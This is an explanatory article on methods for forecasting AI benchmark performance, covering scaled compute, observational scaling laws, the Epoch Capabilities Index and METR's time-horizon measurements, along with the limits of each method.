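David Owen of Epoch AI tested how well compute predicts benchmark performance, using 36 model sizes from 11 architectures that spanned five orders of magnitude of compute. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) summarises the study. Like Finnveden, Owen used a scaling law to estimate each model's loss from its parameters and training tokens. He then converted the loss into scaled compute, the least compute that would reach the same loss with the best split between parameters and tokens. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with 41 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens would match GPT-3's loss. GPT-3's scaled compute is therefore about 1.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, about 40% less than OpenAI actually used.

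Owen held back the results of the strongest models, fitted s-curves relating the other models' test scores to scaled compute, and checked how well the curves predicted the held-back results. The average error on aggregate scores was 6 percentage points for predictions one order of magnitude of compute ahead. Scores on single tasks were harder to predict, with an error below 10% on more than half of the tasks but much larger on some, especially multiple-choice ones. Steep rises were also hard to predict until scores had begun to improve.

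The method predicted that average BIG-bench scores would pass the human level of 80% at about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, with a 90% chance of passing it by 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Those figures are 3 and 25 times Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, so there was an eightfold gap between them even though the forecast was only for an average.

Scaled compute also leaves out whatever its underlying scaling law leaves out, so it would hardly distinguish GPT-3 from the much stronger Gopher. Most developers of leading models no longer publish their training compute.

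### A few common abilities

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found a way to compare models from different developers without knowing how much compute each one used, described in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of the scores that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The first sum, roughly an overall average, captured nearly 80% of the variation. The second emphasised mathematics and code, the third emphasised programming, and the three together captured about 97%.

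Within each family, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute, but the slopes differed. Ten times the compute raised it by 0.52 for Meta's Llama 2 models and only 0.13 for its older OPT models. By these lines, an OPT model trained with 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP is about as capable as a Llama 2 model trained with 3 × 10<sup>22</sup>.

The last step fits an s-curve that predicts the score on a harder task from the three components. Ruan and colleagues tested this by fitting the curves to weaker models and predicting the scores of stronger ones on four BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in points out of 100.

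| Task | Predicting from training compute | Predicting from the three components |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Answering questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Subtracting 3-digit numbers | 25 | 11 |
| Multiplying 2-digit numbers | 35 | 10 |

With dozens of models instead of eight, the sudden jumps looked like steep but smooth curves. Ruan and colleagues published their curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the largest Llama 3.1. They report that the predictions on these tasks held. The method also worked for agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. On one collection of agent tasks, it used data from weaker models to predict the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 to within about 1.5 points.

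These predictions of one test are based on results from other tests, so someone has to build the new model and run the easier benchmarks first. For a model that doesn't exist yet, forecasters still have to forecast the components.

### Release date

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, did that by extrapolating over time. They compared six routes to a benchmark score, starting from either scaled compute or release date. Some went straight to the score. Others first predicted the first component from Ruan's method, or an Elo rating, which comes from people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. The researchers tested the routes on 38 models, fitting each to earlier releases and predicting later ones. These are the typical errors for the best models of their time, in percentage points:

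| Route to the benchmark score | From scaled compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the first component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

For leading models, release date was a better predictor than compute on both indirect routes. The researchers suggest that release date reflects improvements in methods as well as growth in compute. Across all 38 models, compute predicted scores better, since weak and strong models come out in the same month.

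The team predicted Elo rating from date, then benchmark score from Elo rating, because dates and Elo ratings are public. Their main target was SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether an agent can fix real problems in software projects. Scores on it depend heavily on the scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the team's simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one. The team therefore made two forecasts for January 2026, 54% with a simple scaffold and 87% for the best agents.

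Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, one of the highest scores by the forecast date. This was about six points below the second forecast, an error of the size the backtest suggested. The 54% forecast is harder to check because it applies to the team's own scaffold.

The benchmark itself turned out to be flawed. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its 500 problems, which models often failed. At least 82 of the 138 (59.4%) had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. An agent that failed those 82 and solved everything else would score about 84%, so the forecast of 87% may have been impossible to reach honestly. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise scores. The six-point miss is therefore weak evidence about the forecasting method.

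Pimpale and colleagues acknowledged that their sample was small. Some of their test periods lasted only two months. For RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, they expected agents to match experts around December 2026, but their 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark eventually runs out of unsolved problems. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this by combining many benchmarks, using the same kind of statistics that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and fits them so that

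expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(C − D)</sup>)

where a describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If a is 0.1, a model ten points better should score 73%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through others that took both, and Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks as models master the old ones. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

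The rise of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models is for the best model from any developer, while a more recent estimate covers only Anthropic's models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and reported in November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's main figure, which is that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on Anthropic's version of the index (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

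METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published because it includes unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence because Anthropic removed it from the public version. Epoch AI also found acceleration on three measures of capability but noted that they concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

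The claim that progress has doubled in speed also assumes that every point on the scale represents the same amount of progress. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no measure of AI capability has equal units. In the Epoch index, the size of a point depends on the s-curve in the formula. A different curve could rank the models in the same order but stretch one part of the scale, making steady progress look like acceleration or acceleration look like steady progress.

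### METR's time horizon

METR's own measure uses a more familiar unit, human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It doesn't measure how long the model can work unattended, and agents usually finish much faster than people do.

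For each model, METR fits the curve

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log<sub>2</sub>(t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, and α and β are constants fitted to the model's results. The horizon is the value of t at which p is 50%. Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and β is 0.6. It then has a 65% chance on a 30-minute task and a 35% chance on a two-hour one. Its 80% horizon is only 12 minutes, so a model that succeeds half the time on hour-long tasks may be reliable only on far shorter ones.

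The original paper found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the trend. The table gives doubling times in days, with 95% intervals where METR published them.

| Models released since | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 (162 to 223) | 196 |
| 2023 | 165 (129 to 211) | 131 (107 to 161) |
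| 2024 | 109 | 89 |

Horizons have grown faster in recent years, so the estimated doubling time depends on the start date of the fit. A line fitted from 2024 gives a shorter doubling time than one fitted from 2019 because it leaves out the slower early growth. It is also fitted to fewer models, so each one has more influence on the slope.

Changing the tasks had a similar effect. The new suite lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. The trend over the longest period did not change, partly because METR kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

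These differences compound in a forecast. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on the new tasks. After two more years, a doubling time of 196 days gives a horizon of about 70 hours, 131 days gives 250 hours, and 89 days gives 1,570 hours. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counts 40 working hours in a week and 167 in a month. By that count, the forecasts range from under two weeks of work to more than nine months.

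### Where the horizon becomes unreliable

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable. The suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them, relying on estimates for the rest. The longest tasks take about 30 hours. When a model solves most of the tasks, the point where its curve crosses 50% depends on a handful of failures near the edge of the suite. Even for Opus 4.5, whose estimate was well below 16 hours, the interval ran from 170 to 729 minutes.

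Longer tasks would help, but they might not continue the same scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases on METR's chart. Their curves predicted held-out results better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures. They do not dispute the exponential growth so far, but they see no reason why tasks of several days or weeks should follow the same pattern as shorter ones.

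The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reanalyzed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the times as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length could change the slope. This could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest people, for example, and the published data can't rule that out.

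### From test tasks to real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a program scores the results. Work inside a company often has none of these features. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed the company's own research tasks without help:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
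| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months but was still below half, although by then the best horizons on METR's suite had passed the suite's limit. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening.

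The first half of his conclusion has good support, and METR itself has found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check scores it. The evidence for a widening gap is weaker, since it covers only a few months at a few companies. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hold the success rate down.

METR released a new version of its time horizon plot on 20 November 2026, with longer and more open-ended tasks. In the update's title, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe capabilities as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models lag on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations,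 its staff found none of them useful.

### Which of GPT-3's problems return

Forecasters again have few data points. METR's revised trend rests on 11 leading models that differ in nearly everything, whereas OpenAI's eight GPT-3 models shared their training text and design. There will never be many leading models at any one time.

Forecasters also still have to choose a curve. METR uses an exponential because it fits the data much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. METR rejects an s-curve because it has seen no slowdown yet. Without a slowdown, the ceiling is as hard to estimate as it was from GPT-3's scores, and an exponential fit can't show whether a slowdown is coming.

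Any fixed set of tasks eventually saturates. An index can postpone this, but the scale used to measure the trend then keeps changing. METR's time horizons also changed when METR added new tasks in January 2026 and corrected a statistical mistake in March.

Forecasters who extrapolate performance over time don't need to assume that everything except size stays the same. Better training text, post-training, reasoning and mixture-of-experts designs all affect a model's measured performance, so the trend includes their effects, and nobody has to guess a secret parameter count. But the trend doesn't separate these causes. If developers could no longer increase their compute as quickly, or if methods stopped improving, forecasters couldn't have foreseen it from past scores. METR looked for such obstacles at Anthropic and saw no sign of a serious one in the next 12 months, though it changed its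 mind several times during the review and says it has little confidence in that conclusion.
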